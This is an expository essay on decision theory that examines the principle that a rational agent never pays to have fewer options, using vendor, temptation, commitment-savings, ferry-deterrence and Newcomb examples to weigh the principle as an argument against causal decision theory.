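# The principle that a rational agent should not pay to have fewer options, and its use against causal decision theory

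## The principle and the two theories it is used to judge

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what she believes and wants. One of its simpler principles is that a rational agent should never pay to have fewer options. If someone offers her an extra option she does not want, she can ignore it and do whatever she would have done anyway, so the offer should never leave her worse off. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) makes much the same argument in *Harmful Options*, that someone who is doing X and knows a new alternative Y is worse can always keep doing X.

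Here, an *option* is an act the agent can choose now, and a *menu* is the set of options open to her in one decision. The *options principle* is the claim that a rational agent never strictly prefers a menu to the same menu with options added. She may still be indifferent between the two, since many added options are worthless to the person who gets them.

In terms of money, the principle is that she never pays to remove an option. This follows from the first form if her preferences are transitive. Suppose she likes the longer menu at least as much as the shorter one. She likes the shorter menu for free more than the shorter menu at a price. By transitivity, she likes the longer menu for free more than the shorter menu at a price, so she keeps her money. The philosopher Jack Spencer, in *An argument against causal decision theory*, starts from the same thought, that a rational agent "never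 strictly prefers fewer options", and also uses transitivity to reach what he calls the Guaranteed Principle: a rational agent strictly prefers a decision with an option known to yield n dollars to one in which every option is known to yield some smaller sum.

Causal decision theory (CDT), which ranks options by their expected effects, appears to violate this principle. In some problems where someone has predicted the agent's choice and set the payoffs accordingly, an agent who follows CDT will pay to have an option taken away. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020), which favours a rival theory, objects that an agent can ignore bad options, yet a CDT agent has to pay a penalty to have fewer of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, CDT is the prevailing view among those who distinguish it from its main rival, evidential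 decision theory (EDT).

### A proof for the simple case

The argument from ignoring can be turned into a proof if we can measure what a menu is worth. Decision theorists measure belief by *credence*, which runs from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true), and desire by *utility*, which is higher for outcomes the agent wants more. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the agent's credence that it would come about. For simplicity, we will count a dollar as one unit of utility.

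A street vendor can load her cart with only one kind of goods for the day. Her credence that it will be dry is 0.6.

| | Dry (0.6) | Rain (0.4) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ice cream | $100 | $10 | $64 |
| Umbrellas | $20 | $110 | $56 |
| Newspapers | $62 | $62 | $62 |

If she can choose only between umbrellas and newspapers, newspapers are her best option and the menu is worth $62 to her. Adding ice cream raises its value to $64, so she would pay up to $2 to add it. If she instead starts with ice cream and newspapers, the menu is already worth $64. Adding umbrellas doesn't change its value, so she would pay nothing to add them or to keep them off.

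The general proof is no harder. Let M be a menu and let N contain everything in M and perhaps more. Write EU(x) for the expected utility of option x, and let the value of a menu be the expected utility of its best option. Whatever is best in M is also in N. So the best option in N is at least as good as the best in M:

max of EU(x) over N ≥ max of EU(x) over M.

Subtract a positive price from the right-hand side and the inequality becomes strict, which is the cash form of the principle.

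### What the proof takes for granted

The proof is this short because it assumes that the added option changes no other payoff and no credence, that the act of choosing does not itself make the agent worse off, and that she expects to choose well by her present judgment. If any of these assumptions fails, a sensible person may pay to have fewer options.

First, a new option can change the payoffs of the existing ones. If the city gives the vendor a permit to sell beer, her insurer might respond by charging her $10 a day more whether or not she sells any. Beer would bring in less than ice cream, so she won't sell it. But the premium lowers the value of everything on her menu by $10, leaving ice cream worth $54, and she would gain by paying any fee below $10 to give the permit back. Something similar may happen psychologically. Yudkowsky's essay starts from the psychologist Barry Schwartz's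 claim that more choices can make people less happy. The suggested explanation is that people feel losses more keenly than gains, so a diner who picks one dessert from fourteen enjoys it less because she has passed up the other thirteen. This psychology is disputed, but even if it is right, such a diner is no counterexample to the proof, because the longer menu changes what the chosen dessert is worth to her.

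Adding an option can leave an agent worse off if it also changes her credences. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay objected that a blind choice between a lady and a tiger is better than a blind choice between a lady and two tigers. That is true, and anyone would pay to have the second tiger removed. With two closed doors, the agent's credence that the lady is behind the left one is 1/2. Adding a door with another tiger and shuffling the three lowers it to 1/3. If the new door were marked and nobody shuffled the doors, she could ignore it and keep her even chance.

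The tiger example also shows that options need careful description. The agent is able to open the lady's door in both versions, but this doesn't count as an option that the two menus share, because the agent can't knowingly pick that door in either. In *Objects of Choice*, Wolfgang Schwarz (2020) argues that a proper description of an option should contain no information of which the agent is unsure. Someone who finds a shrub that may bear blueberries or poisonous tutsan berries has the option of eating a berry from the shrub, but not the option of eating a blueberry, even if the berries are in fact blueberries. Applying the options principle therefore requires checking that the options on the short menu also appear on the long one, under descriptions that the agent can use and with the same credences attached.

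Having more options can also be evidence that something already settled is worse for the agent. Schwarz's blog post *More on dynamic consistency in CDT* describes a problem with a forecaster in which an agent does worse if she can settle two choices at once than if she has to make them one at a time. Controlling both choices lets her do at least as well in whatever situation the forecaster has set up, but it also makes it likely that the forecaster has set up a worse one. More control is therefore no disadvantage within a given situation, but it is a disadvantage when we compare the situations she should expect with and without it. The proof doesn't cover this second comparison because it holds the situation fixed.

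The assumption that choosing uses no resources is false for every real agent. Yudkowsky notes that agents with limited reasoning use up computation on each option they evaluate, and that a one-line chess program would be unbeatable if the winning move were always the only legal one. Nobody in the dispute over CDT gives this much weight, because the agents they discuss are idealised and have only two or three options.

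The remaining assumption, that the agent expects to choose well, is where the dispute gets difficult. Spencer imagines a person with a brain lesion that makes him choose among the worst options on certain kinds of menu. This person should prefer a small menu that doesn't trigger the lesion to a larger one that does. Spencer accepts this and restricts his principle to perfectly rational agents who fully expect to pick one of the best available options. He also stipulates that they know their utilities will not change and that they will not lose information. These conditions exclude people who are drunk, people with amnesia and people whose tastes are about to change.

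Do they also exclude a follower of CDT? She has no lesion and chooses correctly by the standards of her own theory, but she may foresee that her choice will go badly. Yudkowsky discusses such an agent in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor has filled a closed box only if it forecast that the agent would leave a second box alone. He holds that an ideal agent who at first may take only the closed box, and then gains the freedom to take both, should not regret that freedom. If she does, he writes, she is fighting her own "ritual of cognition". A defender of CDT will see no reason to accept this criticism without first being shown which choice is rational, and the options principle cannot settle that by itself.

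### The economists' axiom

Economists have a version of the principle too, though they use it for another purpose. The economist David Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied how people rank "opportunity sets" from which they will later choose a single object. The central condition on these rankings is that a set is at least as good as all of its subsets. In symbols, where ≽ means "is at least as good as":

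if A ⊇ B, then A ≽ B.

This is the weak form of the options principle, except that Kreps assumes it, whereas in the vendor example it followed from the arithmetic. Kreps assumes it because he wanted to allow for something the simple proof leaves out. If a menu is worth what its best option is worth now, then two menus combined are worth no more than the better of the two. In Kreps's framework, the combination may be strictly better than either menu alone, and Kreps proves that someone with such preferences behaves as if she were uncertain about her own future tastes.

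The vendor example can also illustrate this with weather in place of tastes. Suppose she will see the sky before she loads the cart. Ice cream alone is still worth $64 and umbrellas alone $56. With both available, she will sell ice cream if it is dry and umbrellas if it rains, for an expected 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 110 = $104. This is $40 more than she would expect from the better single menu. Seeing the sky before she chooses between the two is also worth $40. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* reports a general result that I. J. Good proved in 1967, that an expected utility maximiser will always seek free evidence that may bear on her decision. Good's theorem is closely related to the options principle, since she can keep her original choice whatever the evidence turns out to be.

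Economists still rely on Kreps's condition, but they also feel free to weaken it. *Posterior-Separable Costs and Menu Preferences* (2025) assumes that combining two menus never makes things worse, "because flexibility is never harmful". *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026) replaces the condition with an axiom called Conservatism, under which adding an act does no harm if the menu already dominates that act state by state. For example, the vendor can safely add newspapers to a menu of ice cream and umbrellas, because ice cream does better than newspapers on a dry day and umbrellas do better on a wet one, although neither does better on both. The axiom does not cover adding acts that the menu does not dominate, so a decision maker may satisfy it and still want some options removed.

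This literature gives critics of CDT little support. Kreps's theorem describes people whose preferences satisfy his condition. The case against CDT depends on the claim that rationality *requires* everyone to have such preferences, including agents whose choices someone else has predicted, and no representation theorem establishes that.

### Evidential and causal decision theory

The vendor's choice of stock has nothing to do with the weather, so expected utility has needed no refinement so far. Most decisions are not like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article on causal decision theory gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether they are going to pass the exam or fail it, so they should not study. The student overlooks that studying makes passing more likely. The probabilities in the calculation must depend on the act, and EDT and CDT differ over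 how.

Both can start from a list of the ways the world might be in respects that the agent cannot now influence. Each entry, K, says how the things she cares about would turn out under each of her options. (The philosopher David Lewis called these entries dependency hypotheses.) Write C for her credences and u for her utilities. EDT then scores an option A by

V(A) = Σ C(K | A) × u(A and K),

summing over the K's, where C(K | A) is her credence in K on the supposition that she performs A. CDT scores it by

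U(A) = Σ C(K) × u(A and K).

The formulas differ only in that EDT treats the option as evidence about K and CDT does not. V(A) measures how good the agent would expect things to be if she learned that she had chosen A. U(A) measures how good she expects A to make things, given that her choice does not affect K. In *Escaping the Cycle*, Dmitri Gallow concludes from cases where V(A) and U(A) diverge that an agent should sometimes be sad to learn that she is choosing rationally.

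CDT and EDT can agree about the student's decision. Suppose passing is worth 100 and the effort of studying subtracts 10. Her credence is 0.3 that she would pass either way, 0.5 that she would pass only if she studied, and 0.2 that she would fail either way. CDT assigns studying a value of 0.3 × 90 + 0.5 × 90 + 0.2 × (−10) = 70, and not studying a value of 0.3 × 100 = 30. If her choice gives her no evidence about which of the three descriptions fits her, then C(K | A) equals C(K), so EDT assigns the same values and also recommends studying. The two theories agree for this reason in most textbook decision problems.

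Suppose instead that studying makes no difference to anyone's result: strong students pass and weak ones fail. The student's credence that she is strong is 0.5. But strong students tend to be the ones who study, so her credence that she is strong is 0.9 conditional on studying and 0.1 conditional on not studying. EDT gives studying a value of 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × (−10) = 80, against 10 for staying in bed. CDT gives studying a value of 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × (−10) = 40, against 50 for staying in bed. An EDT agent therefore studies because doing so would be good news about her abilities, while a CDT agent stays in bed because studying would not improve her result.

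The CDT agent can argue that, whether she is strong or weak, she is 10 better off not studying, and nothing she does now will change which she is. The general rule is *causal dominance*, which *Timeless Decision Theory* states roughly as follows: an agent should choose A over B if she prefers A whether or not some condition holds, and her choice has no influence on whether it holds. CDT always obeys this rule because it gives each K the same weight for every option, so if A beats B in every K, A has the higher weighted average. In EDT the weights depend on the option, so a dominated option can score highest. Not everyone who agrees with CDT about Newcomb's problem accepts causal dominance. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells argue for taking both boxes but maintain that causal dominance is false and offer counterexamples to it.

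A *predictor* is someone who forecasts the agent's choice with known reliability and sets the payoffs according to that forecast before she chooses. The forecast plays the same role as ability in the student's case. Her act can't influence it, because it is already fixed, but if the predictor is reliable, her act is strong evidence of what it was. Predictors are useful to philosophers because they allow an act to be as strong evidence as one likes of something it doesn't influence. They also raise a difficulty for the proof of the options principle, since a predictor who knows that the menu has changed may make a different forecast and set different payoffs.

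### How a causal decision theorist regards her own later choices

An agent who pays to have fewer options must do so before she chooses among them, so she has to put a value on a choice she has not yet made. The argument against CDT depends heavily on how CDT values that later choice.

An option is an act the agent can choose *now*. She can choose tomorrow's acts tomorrow, but she cannot perform them today. A *plan* specifies what to choose at every point in a sequence, and it is not an option because she cannot carry it out all at once. The encyclopedia's article on causal decision theory therefore applies the rule of maximising utility only to options under the agent's direct control, and counts a sequence of choices as rational if each choice in it is rational.

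She therefore treats her later choices as she treats rain, assigning credences to them and weighting outcomes by those credences. The encyclopedia's general article on decision theory calls this the sophisticated approach to sequential choice. On the naïve approach, by contrast, the agent assumes that every path is open to her and starts along the best one, even if she could have predicted that she would leave it halfway. In Gallow's example, an agent can take one box now or go on to choose between two others, and she knows which of those two she would take. Her decision now is between the first box and the one she would take later.

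In symbols, Spencer's calculation of the value of going on to face a later menu with options x is

U(go) = Σ C(K) × [Σ C(x | go and K) × u(x and K)],

where the outer sum runs over the K's and the inner one over the options. There is no maximum anywhere in this formula. Instead of the best option on the later menu, there is an average over what she thinks she will choose. Suppose the vendor will load her cart tomorrow, before seeing the sky, and has a credence of 0.25 that she will load umbrellas out of habit and 0.75 that she will load ice cream. Tomorrow's menu is now worth 0.75 × 64 + 0.25 × 56 = $62 to her. She would pay up to $2 tonight to have somebody lock the umbrellas away.

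If she were certain of choosing the ice cream, the average would be $64, which is the maximum, and the options principle would hold again. When no predictor is involved, the same is broadly true of any CDT agent who knows that she will still be following CDT tomorrow, with the same desires and no surprising news. The principle can fail when there is a predictor, because the credence in the inner sum, C(x | go and K), may vary with K.

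A simple case shows how. One of two closed boxes contains $100 and the other is empty. A predictor who is right 90% of the time has put the money in whichever box it forecast the agent would *not* take. An agent who follows CDT doesn't know which box has the money, so her credence is 0.5 for each, and when she chooses she gives each a U-value of 0.5 × 100 = $50. The day before, however, she values facing the boxes at only $10. Whichever box has the money, she will probably take the other, so her chance of finding it is 0.1 and the formula gives $10. She would therefore give up the choice for a sure $20, while knowing that once she faces the boxes she will value each at $50. An agent who follows EDT has no such gap in this case, because she values each box at $10 when she chooses and values facing them at $10 the day before.

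Arif Ahmed (2018), in *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective*, treats the mismatch as a symptom of what is wrong with CDT. While an agent is choosing an act, CDT gives no weight to what the act indicates about things it can't affect, but once she has chosen it, that same evidence bears on her later decisions. Ahmed attributes this to the idea that agents have a special perspective on the acts they are contemplating, from which connections that any observer can see are either irrelevant or invisible, and he rejects CDT for that reason. Defenders of CDT can answer that choosing an act and forecasting one are different tasks, and that it would be odd to use the same number for both. The day before she chooses a box, the agent is estimating how well someone who chooses it will do, and being that person gives her no extra control.

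She can gain some control only by *binding* herself, which means making it impossible to choose otherwise later or attaching a large enough penalty to doing so. Binding is an act she can perform now, so its value under CDT depends on its expected effects, like that of any other present option. If she expects her free choice to turn out worse than the bound one by more than the price of binding, then under CDT she should pay to bind herself.

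## Temptation and deterrence, two cases without a predictor

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses has to sail past the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He wants to hear the song and survive, so he has his crew plug their ears with wax and tie him to the mast. He orders them to tighten the ropes if he begs to be released. He begs, they tighten the ropes, and the ship sails past. Ulysses gave up the option of going to the Sirens, and few readers have thought him irrational for it.

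The proof of the options principle fails here because Ulysses doesn't expect to choose well, by his present judgment, once he hears the song. Suppose getting home is worth 100 to him and dying is worth 0, and he has credence 0.9 that he would go to the Sirens if free. If he weights each outcome by how likely he thinks he is to choose it, staying free has an expected value of 0.1 × 100 = 10. With the ropes on he is sure of the 100, so he should accept them if their discomfort reduces that value by less than 90.

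### Tastes that change

Economists usually trace their interest in such cases to Robert Strotz's 1955 work on changing tastes. *Temptation and Self-Control* (Gul and Pesendorfer 2001) describes the approach that began with Strotz, in which a person's present preferences differ from her later ones, and she binds herself because her present self wants to "game" her future self.

Someone prefers 200 pesos today to 300 pesos in a month, but she also prefers 300 pesos in seven months to 200 pesos in six. In six months, if she is still as impatient as she is today, she will take 200 pesos immediately rather than wait another month for 300. Today she would prefer that she wait, so she has a reason to pay something now to have the 200-peso option removed.

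When she takes the 200 pesos, she makes no mistake by her standards at the time, so it is hard to say whether removing the option benefits her. Gul and Pesendorfer point out that Strotz's approach counts a change as a clear improvement only if all of a person's successive selves gain from it, and here the later self loses an option she would have used. A defender of the options principle could add that the two selves are somewhat like two people with different tastes, and it is not very surprising that one person would pay to restrict another.

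### A temptation that she resists

Gul and Pesendorfer's own model is harder to explain away like this, because the person's preferences stay the same throughout. In their example, a woman chooses a restaurant in the morning and a meal at lunchtime. In the morning she prefers a vegetarian meal to a hamburger, but she knows that by lunchtime she may crave the hamburger. Her morning choice is really a choice among menus, and there are three ways she might rank them (≻ means "is strictly better than" and ~ means "is exactly as good as"):

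- The hamburger doesn't tempt her: {vegetarian} ~ {both} ≻ {hamburger}.
- It tempts her and she gives in: {vegetarian} ≻ {both} ~ {hamburger}.
- It tempts her and she resists: {vegetarian} ≻ {both} ≻ {hamburger}.

In all three rankings, the menu with both meals is no better than the vegetarian menu and no worse than the hamburger menu. Gul and Pesendorfer turn this into an axiom, *set betweenness*. If menu A is at least as good as menu B, then the menu that combines them lies between the two:

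if A ≽ B, then A ≽ A ∪ B ≽ B.

Kreps's condition, that a menu is at least as good as any part of it, implies A ∪ B ≽ A, while set betweenness implies A ≽ A ∪ B whenever A is better than B. Someone who satisfies both must be indifferent between A and A ∪ B, and so judges a menu only by its best item, as in the simple proof of the options principle. Someone who satisfies only Kreps's condition may value flexibility for its own sake, and someone who satisfies only set betweenness may prefer to have less of it.

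Gul and Pesendorfer prove that a person's preferences over menus satisfy set betweenness, along with versions of three standard axioms of expected utility theory, exactly when we can represent them by

U(A) = max over A of [u(x) + v(x)] − max over A of v(y).

Here u measures how good a meal is when it is the only one on offer, and v measures how tempting it is. At lunchtime she picks the meal with the highest u + v, which is a compromise between what she wants on reflection and what she craves. The v of the most tempting meal on the menu is then subtracted from this total, whether she eats that meal or not. If she picks x, the cost of self-control is the v of the most tempting meal minus the v of x.

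Let the vegetarian meal have u = 10 and v = 0. The hamburger has u = 4, and its v depends on how strong the craving is.

| Menu | Mild craving (v = 3) | Strong craving (v = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Vegetarian only | 10 | 10 |
| Hamburger only | 4 | 4 |
| Both | 7 (she eats vegetarian) | 4 (she eats the hamburger) |

With the mild craving, the menu with both meals is worth max(10 + 0, 4 + 3) − 3 = 7. She would pay up to 3 to go to a vegetarian restaurant, although she would order the same meal at either place. With the strong craving she would pay up to 6, because she would give in if both meals were on the menu.

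The mild craving is a problem for the argument that an agent can always ignore an option she doesn't want. The woman ignores the hamburger in the sense that she doesn't order it, but she is still worse off because it is on offer. Yudkowsky gives a similar example in *Harmful Options*, a computer game with a side corridor, always in view, that leads past all the enemies to the goal. A player who never takes the corridor may still enjoy the game less. Both cases violate the proof's assumption that adding an option doesn't change the payoffs of the others. Having a hamburger to resist reduces the value of a vegetarian meal to the woman from 10 to 7.

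Set betweenness does not hold for every kind of temptation. If resisting several temptations is more tiring than resisting the worst one alone, a combined menu could be worse than either of the menus it combines. Gul and Pesendorfer rule this out to keep their model close to the standard one.

It is difficult to tell from lunch orders whether anyone is really like the woman with the mild craving, because someone who resists a hamburger orders the same thing as someone who never wanted it. Toussaert (2018), in *Eliciting Temptation and Self-Control Through Menu Choices*, got around this in a laboratory by asking subjects to rank menus that did or did not give them access to a tempting story. A random mechanism then decided which menu each subject got, so some who had wanted the story taken away had to face it anyway. Between a quarter and a third of the subjects ranked the menus as someone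 with self-control would, and virtually all of those who then faced the story resisted it, as they had expected to.

### Spencer's lesion

Someone with steady tastes and no temptation to resist could still have a reason to avoid a menu if they expect to choose badly from it, like the man with the brain lesion in Spencer's example.

Suppose one decision offers a choice between receiving $40 and paying $1,000, while another has only one option, receiving $35. In Spencer's terms, the first *guarantees* $40 and the second *forces* $35, so a rational agent should prefer the first. But the man with the lesion should take the $35, because he knows that he would pay the $1,000 even though he could take the $40.

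He is sensibly protecting himself from a bad disposition, but a perfectly rational agent "never needs to protect herself from her own choice-making dispositions", so Spencer restricts the Guaranteed Principle to agents who expect to choose rationally. The restriction seems right as far as it goes, and it also excludes Ulysses if we consider going to the Sirens irrational. The principle doesn't cover Strotz's impatient saver either, because Spencer also assumes that the agent knows her utilities won't change.

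The woman at lunch is a harder case. Her preferences don't change, and on Gul and Pesendorfer's account she makes the best choice she can from whatever menu she gets, so she has a reason to prefer the shorter menu even if she expects to choose rationally. She isn't a counterexample to Spencer's principle, because he states it for agents who care only about money, and she also cares about how hard lunch is. Anyone extending the principle to people with other concerns has to say that the two menus differ in more than the number of meals, since choosing the vegetarian meal is a struggle when the menu is longer but not when it is shorter.

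### Savings accounts that lock

These examples show that it can be sensible to pay for fewer options. The best-known evidence on how well people do this comes from an experiment with the Green Bank of Caraga, a small rural bank on the island of Mindanao in the Philippines. *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, a 2006 paper by the economists Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, reports the experiment. The economists designed an account that barred a client from withdrawing her money until she reached a date or an amount she had chosen, except in emergencies such as illness. It paid 4% interest, the same as an ordinary account. A client who judged a set of options only by the best one in it would have had no reason to want the new account, since she could leave her money untouched in an ordinary one.

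The researchers first asked 1,777 current and former clients questions like the one about 200 and 300 pesos. About 27% were more impatient about the present than about the future, and about 20% were the other way round. The bank's marketers then visited a randomly chosen group at home, urged them to save, and offered them the account. A second group got the same visit without the offer, and a third got no visit.

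Of the 710 clients who received the offer, 202 (28%) opened an account. Women who were more impatient about the present were about 16 percentage points more likely to do so, as one would expect if they were protecting themselves from their later choices. The effect for men was small and not statistically significant. After a year, average savings had risen by 411 pesos (about $8) more among clients assigned to the offer than in the group without a visit, a difference equal to 81% of what the clients assigned to the offer had saved before the experiment.

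That is a big effect for an account whose only added benefit is a lock, but it is statistically significant only at the 10% level. The average difference from the group that got a visit but no offer is not statistically distinguishable from zero, though clients who got the offer were about 6 percentage points more likely to have increased their savings at all. Half of the new accounts received no deposit after the opening one.

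The effect also faded. In *Household Decision Making and Savings Impacts*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) found from the bank's records that after 32 months the increase was only 33% and no longer statistically significant. Only 26 of the 202 clients had used the money for the goal they set at the start. Perhaps people returned to their old habits because the bank did not keep promoting the account.

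A later experiment suggests that many people who bind themselves do it badly. John (2018), in *When Commitment Fails*, worked with a different bank on Mindanao and 913 people from low-income areas. Half were offered an account that required regular deposits, with a penalty for stopping that they chose themselves. On average, those offered the account saved 429 pesos more than the control group. But 55% of those who opened one defaulted and paid the penalty, which was about a day's wage. Most either stopped right after the first deposit or finished the whole plan, and John argues that bad luck would not produce this pattern. More likely, those who defaulted had chosen penalties that were too small. If spending the money is worth 5 more to someone at the time than depositing it, a penalty of 6 will stop her, but with a penalty of 3 she will spend it anyway and end up 3 worse off than if she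 had never signed.

John also offered a quarter of the sample the account from the 2006 experiment. The average effect on savings was nearly the same as before, and 79% of the people who opened it made no further deposits.

Two studies give further evidence against the idea that demand for restrictions reflects self-knowledge. *Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2019) reports that when gym members were offered contracts, about half of those who committed themselves to going more often also took up contracts to go *less* often. It is hard to think of a self-control problem that would make both attractive, so some of these people must have been confused, guessing, or agreeing to whatever they were offered. *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice* (Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger, 2014) reports that about half of the customers of two grocery delivery programmes chose to bind themselves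 to the food they had ordered in advance, but the customers who changed their minds most were less likely to do so.

Ulysses still had good reason to be tied to the mast, because he knew what the song would do to him and the ropes were strong enough. Many of the savers and gym members seem not to have known how temptation would affect them, so their accepting a restriction is weak evidence that they had good reason to.

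### Options that other people know about

Another explanation of why people wanted the locked account is that it protected their savings from a spouse. A wife may want this protection even if she has no weakness of will herself. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2010) found in *Female Empowerment* that being offered an account gave married women more say in household decisions, especially those who had little say before. One client in the earlier follow-up complained that her husband would not let her save because they needed to be able to get at the money. A husband has less reason to press his wife for the money if he knows that she can't withdraw it.

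The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that giving up some freedom of action can be an advantage in a bargain or a conflict, provided that the other side knows about it. An army that burns the bridge behind it can't retreat, and an enemy who knows this may decide not to attack. In such cases, giving up an option can help even someone who has complete self-control and stable tastes and expects to choose perfectly.

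Suppose a woman owns the only ferry to an island and earns $10 million as long as she has no competition. A rival is thinking of starting a second ferry. If he starts one, she can share the market with him or fight him by cutting her fares.

| | Owner earns | Rival earns |
|---|---|---|
| Rival stays out | 10 | 0 |
| Rival enters, owner shares | 4 | 3 |
| Rival enters, owner fights | 0 | −2 |

The rival works out what she would do if he entered. Sharing would give her 4 and fighting would give her nothing, so she would share. He would then earn 3, which is better than staying out, so he enters and she earns 4. Announcing that she will fight would not help her, because he knows that she is rational and that once he has entered she will have no reason to carry out the threat.

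Suppose she can sign a contract with the island's hotels that obliges her to undercut any competitor, which removes the option of sharing. If the rival enters, she has to fight and he loses 2, so he stays out and she earns 10 instead of 4. The contract is worth 6 to her, and she should sign it at any price below that.

The option of sharing harms her only because the rival knows that she has it. To see this, we can vary what she can do and what he believes separately:

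| | Rival thinks she can share | Rival thinks she can only fight |
|---|---|---|
| She can share or fight | He enters, she earns 4 | He stays out, she earns 10 |
| She can only fight | He enters, she earns 0 | He stays out, she earns 10 |

Within each column, losing the option never helps her. If the rival thinks she can share, losing it leaves her 4 worse off, and if he thinks she can't, it makes no difference. The options principle therefore holds as long as we keep the rival's beliefs fixed. She gains 6 only by moving from the top left of the table to the bottom right, where she has lost the option and he no longer thinks she can share.

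She should therefore pay nothing for a secret contract. More generally, let q be her credence that the rival will hear about the contract before he decides, and assume that otherwise he enters. Signing then gives her 10q on average, against 4 if she doesn't sign, so the most she should pay is 10q − 4. At q = 0.7 that is 3. At q = 0.4 or below she should not sign, because the risk of a fare war is too great. If she could fool the rival into thinking that she had signed, she would get the 10 for free.

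Spencer's restriction to agents who expect to choose rationally does not exclude the ferry owner. She expects to choose rationally, and her rival enters because he expects her to as well. An owner with Spencer's lesion would do better if the lesion made her fight and the rival knew about it, because he would stay out and she would earn 10 without paying anyone.

The owner's case falls outside the principle for a different reason. Spencer requires that the two decisions being compared differ only in the extra options, and counts the agent's credences as part of a decision. Adding the option to share raises the owner's credence that the rival will enter from 0 to 1. This violates the simple proof's assumption that adding an option leaves the agent's credences unchanged.

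CDT and EDT agree about all of this. The rival decides after she signs, and he stays out *because* she signed, so the contract has good effects as well as being good news. On either theory, signing is worth 10 minus the price, and not signing is worth 4. A predictor may also know which options the agent has, and it is disputed whether that makes him relevantly like the rival, but nothing she does now can deter a predictor who has already made his forecast and set the payoffs.

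## Newcomb's problem and the price of being bound to one box

In 1969 the philosopher Robert Nozick published a puzzle devised by the physicist William Newcomb. An agent has two boxes before her. One is transparent and contains $1,000. The other is closed and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the closed box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Yesterday a predictor forecast her choice. It put the million in the closed box if it forecast that she would take only that box, and left the box empty if it forecast that she would take both. The predictor is right about 99% of one-boxers and 99% of two-boxers. The agent knows all of this.

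| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| She takes only the closed box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The puzzle also requires that the agent can't infer the forecast from what she knows about herself before she chooses. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, discusses a story in which a philosophy student faces the boxes after a predictor has asked her only whether she studies philosophy. She knows that nearly all philosophy students take both boxes, so she can work out that the closed box is empty. Her choice then gives her no further evidence about its contents, so EDT, like CDT, recommends taking both boxes. In a real Newcomb problem, whatever else the agent knows, she thinks the forecast has a 99% chance of matching whichever choice she makes.

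### The case for one box and the case for two

EDT uses the choice as evidence of the forecast:

V(one box) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

V(both boxes) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

Neal calculates that EDT recommends taking one box as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60% of the time, but Neal thinks many people would still take only one.

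CDT uses the agent's credence c that the million is in the closed box, and keeps c the same for both options. Taking one box is then worth c × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth c × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so taking both is better by $1,000 for every value of c. Nozick asked readers to imagine a friend who can see into the closed box from behind. The friend isn't allowed to speak, but the agent knows the friend would advise taking both, whether the box holds a million dollars or nothing.

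Neal defends two-boxing by imagining an ordinary predictor. Suppose Norwegians and Italians settled a town, and the predictor forecasts people's choices with 80% accuracy from church membership, library loans or bowling scores. A resident's choice is evidence of the forecast because the background that influenced her thinking also influenced earlier participants like her, from whom the predictor learned. Neal compares her to someone who enjoys smoking and believes that smoking is harmless and that a lesion causes both cancer and the inclination to smoke. Almost everyone agrees that this person should smoke. Neal argues that if the resident knew exactly which causes linked her choice to the forecast, she should clearly take both boxes, and that since this is true whatever the causes are, she should take both even without knowing them.

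Arif Ahmed rejects this kind of inference. As Neal reports, Ahmed replies that the agent faces different problems before and after she gets the information. Her choice is a sign of what is in the box before she gets the information but not after, so different choices could be rational at the two times. Assuming that this change makes no difference amounts to assuming that EDT is false. The same reply works against the argument from the silent friend, who knows something the agent doesn't. Neither side has an argument here that the other has to accept.

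### Before the forecast and after it

Suppose the agent follows CDT and learns that she will face the boxes before the predictor has examined her. She expects to take both, and she expects the predictor to foresee this, so her position is worth $11,000 to her. Now someone offers to make it impossible for her to take the transparent box. If the predictor is as reliable about her when she is bound as when she is free, being bound is worth $990,000. She should therefore pay up to $979,000 to have an option taken away. For a predictor with reliability r, the most she should pay is

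(2r − 1) × $1,000,000 − $1,000,

which is $799,000 at 90% reliability and $199,000 at 60%.

An EDT agent would pay nothing to be bound to one box, because she expects to take one box anyway and so already values her position at $990,000. This contrast makes the case look bad for CDT.

Nobody denies that the CDT agent is right to pay to be bound, given how she expects to choose. Schwarz's *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* calls it uncontroversial that someone who can commit herself to one box before the prediction should do so. Because the prediction hasn't been made yet, binding herself influences it in her favor, much as the ferry owner's contract influenced her rival. Schwarz adds that an agent who has bound herself later carries out her plan like an automaton rather than deciding to take one box, so her taking one box doesn't show that a rational agent could choose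 it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a milder preparation, in which she cultivates a disposition to take one box and later does so freely. A defender of CDT can call this preparation rational and still call the later choice irrational.

Once the predictor has filled the boxes, an agent who follows causal decision theory would instead rather stay free to take both. The table shows the agent's expected payoffs by when the offer is made.

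| When the offer comes | Only the closed box | Free to take both | What she would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the forecast | $990,000 | $11,000 | Up to $979,000 to be bound |
| After the forecast, if the predictor examined her while she was free | $10,000 | $11,000 | Up to $1,000 to stay free |
| After the forecast, if the predictor examined her while she was bound | $990,000 | $991,000 | Up to $1,000 to be released |

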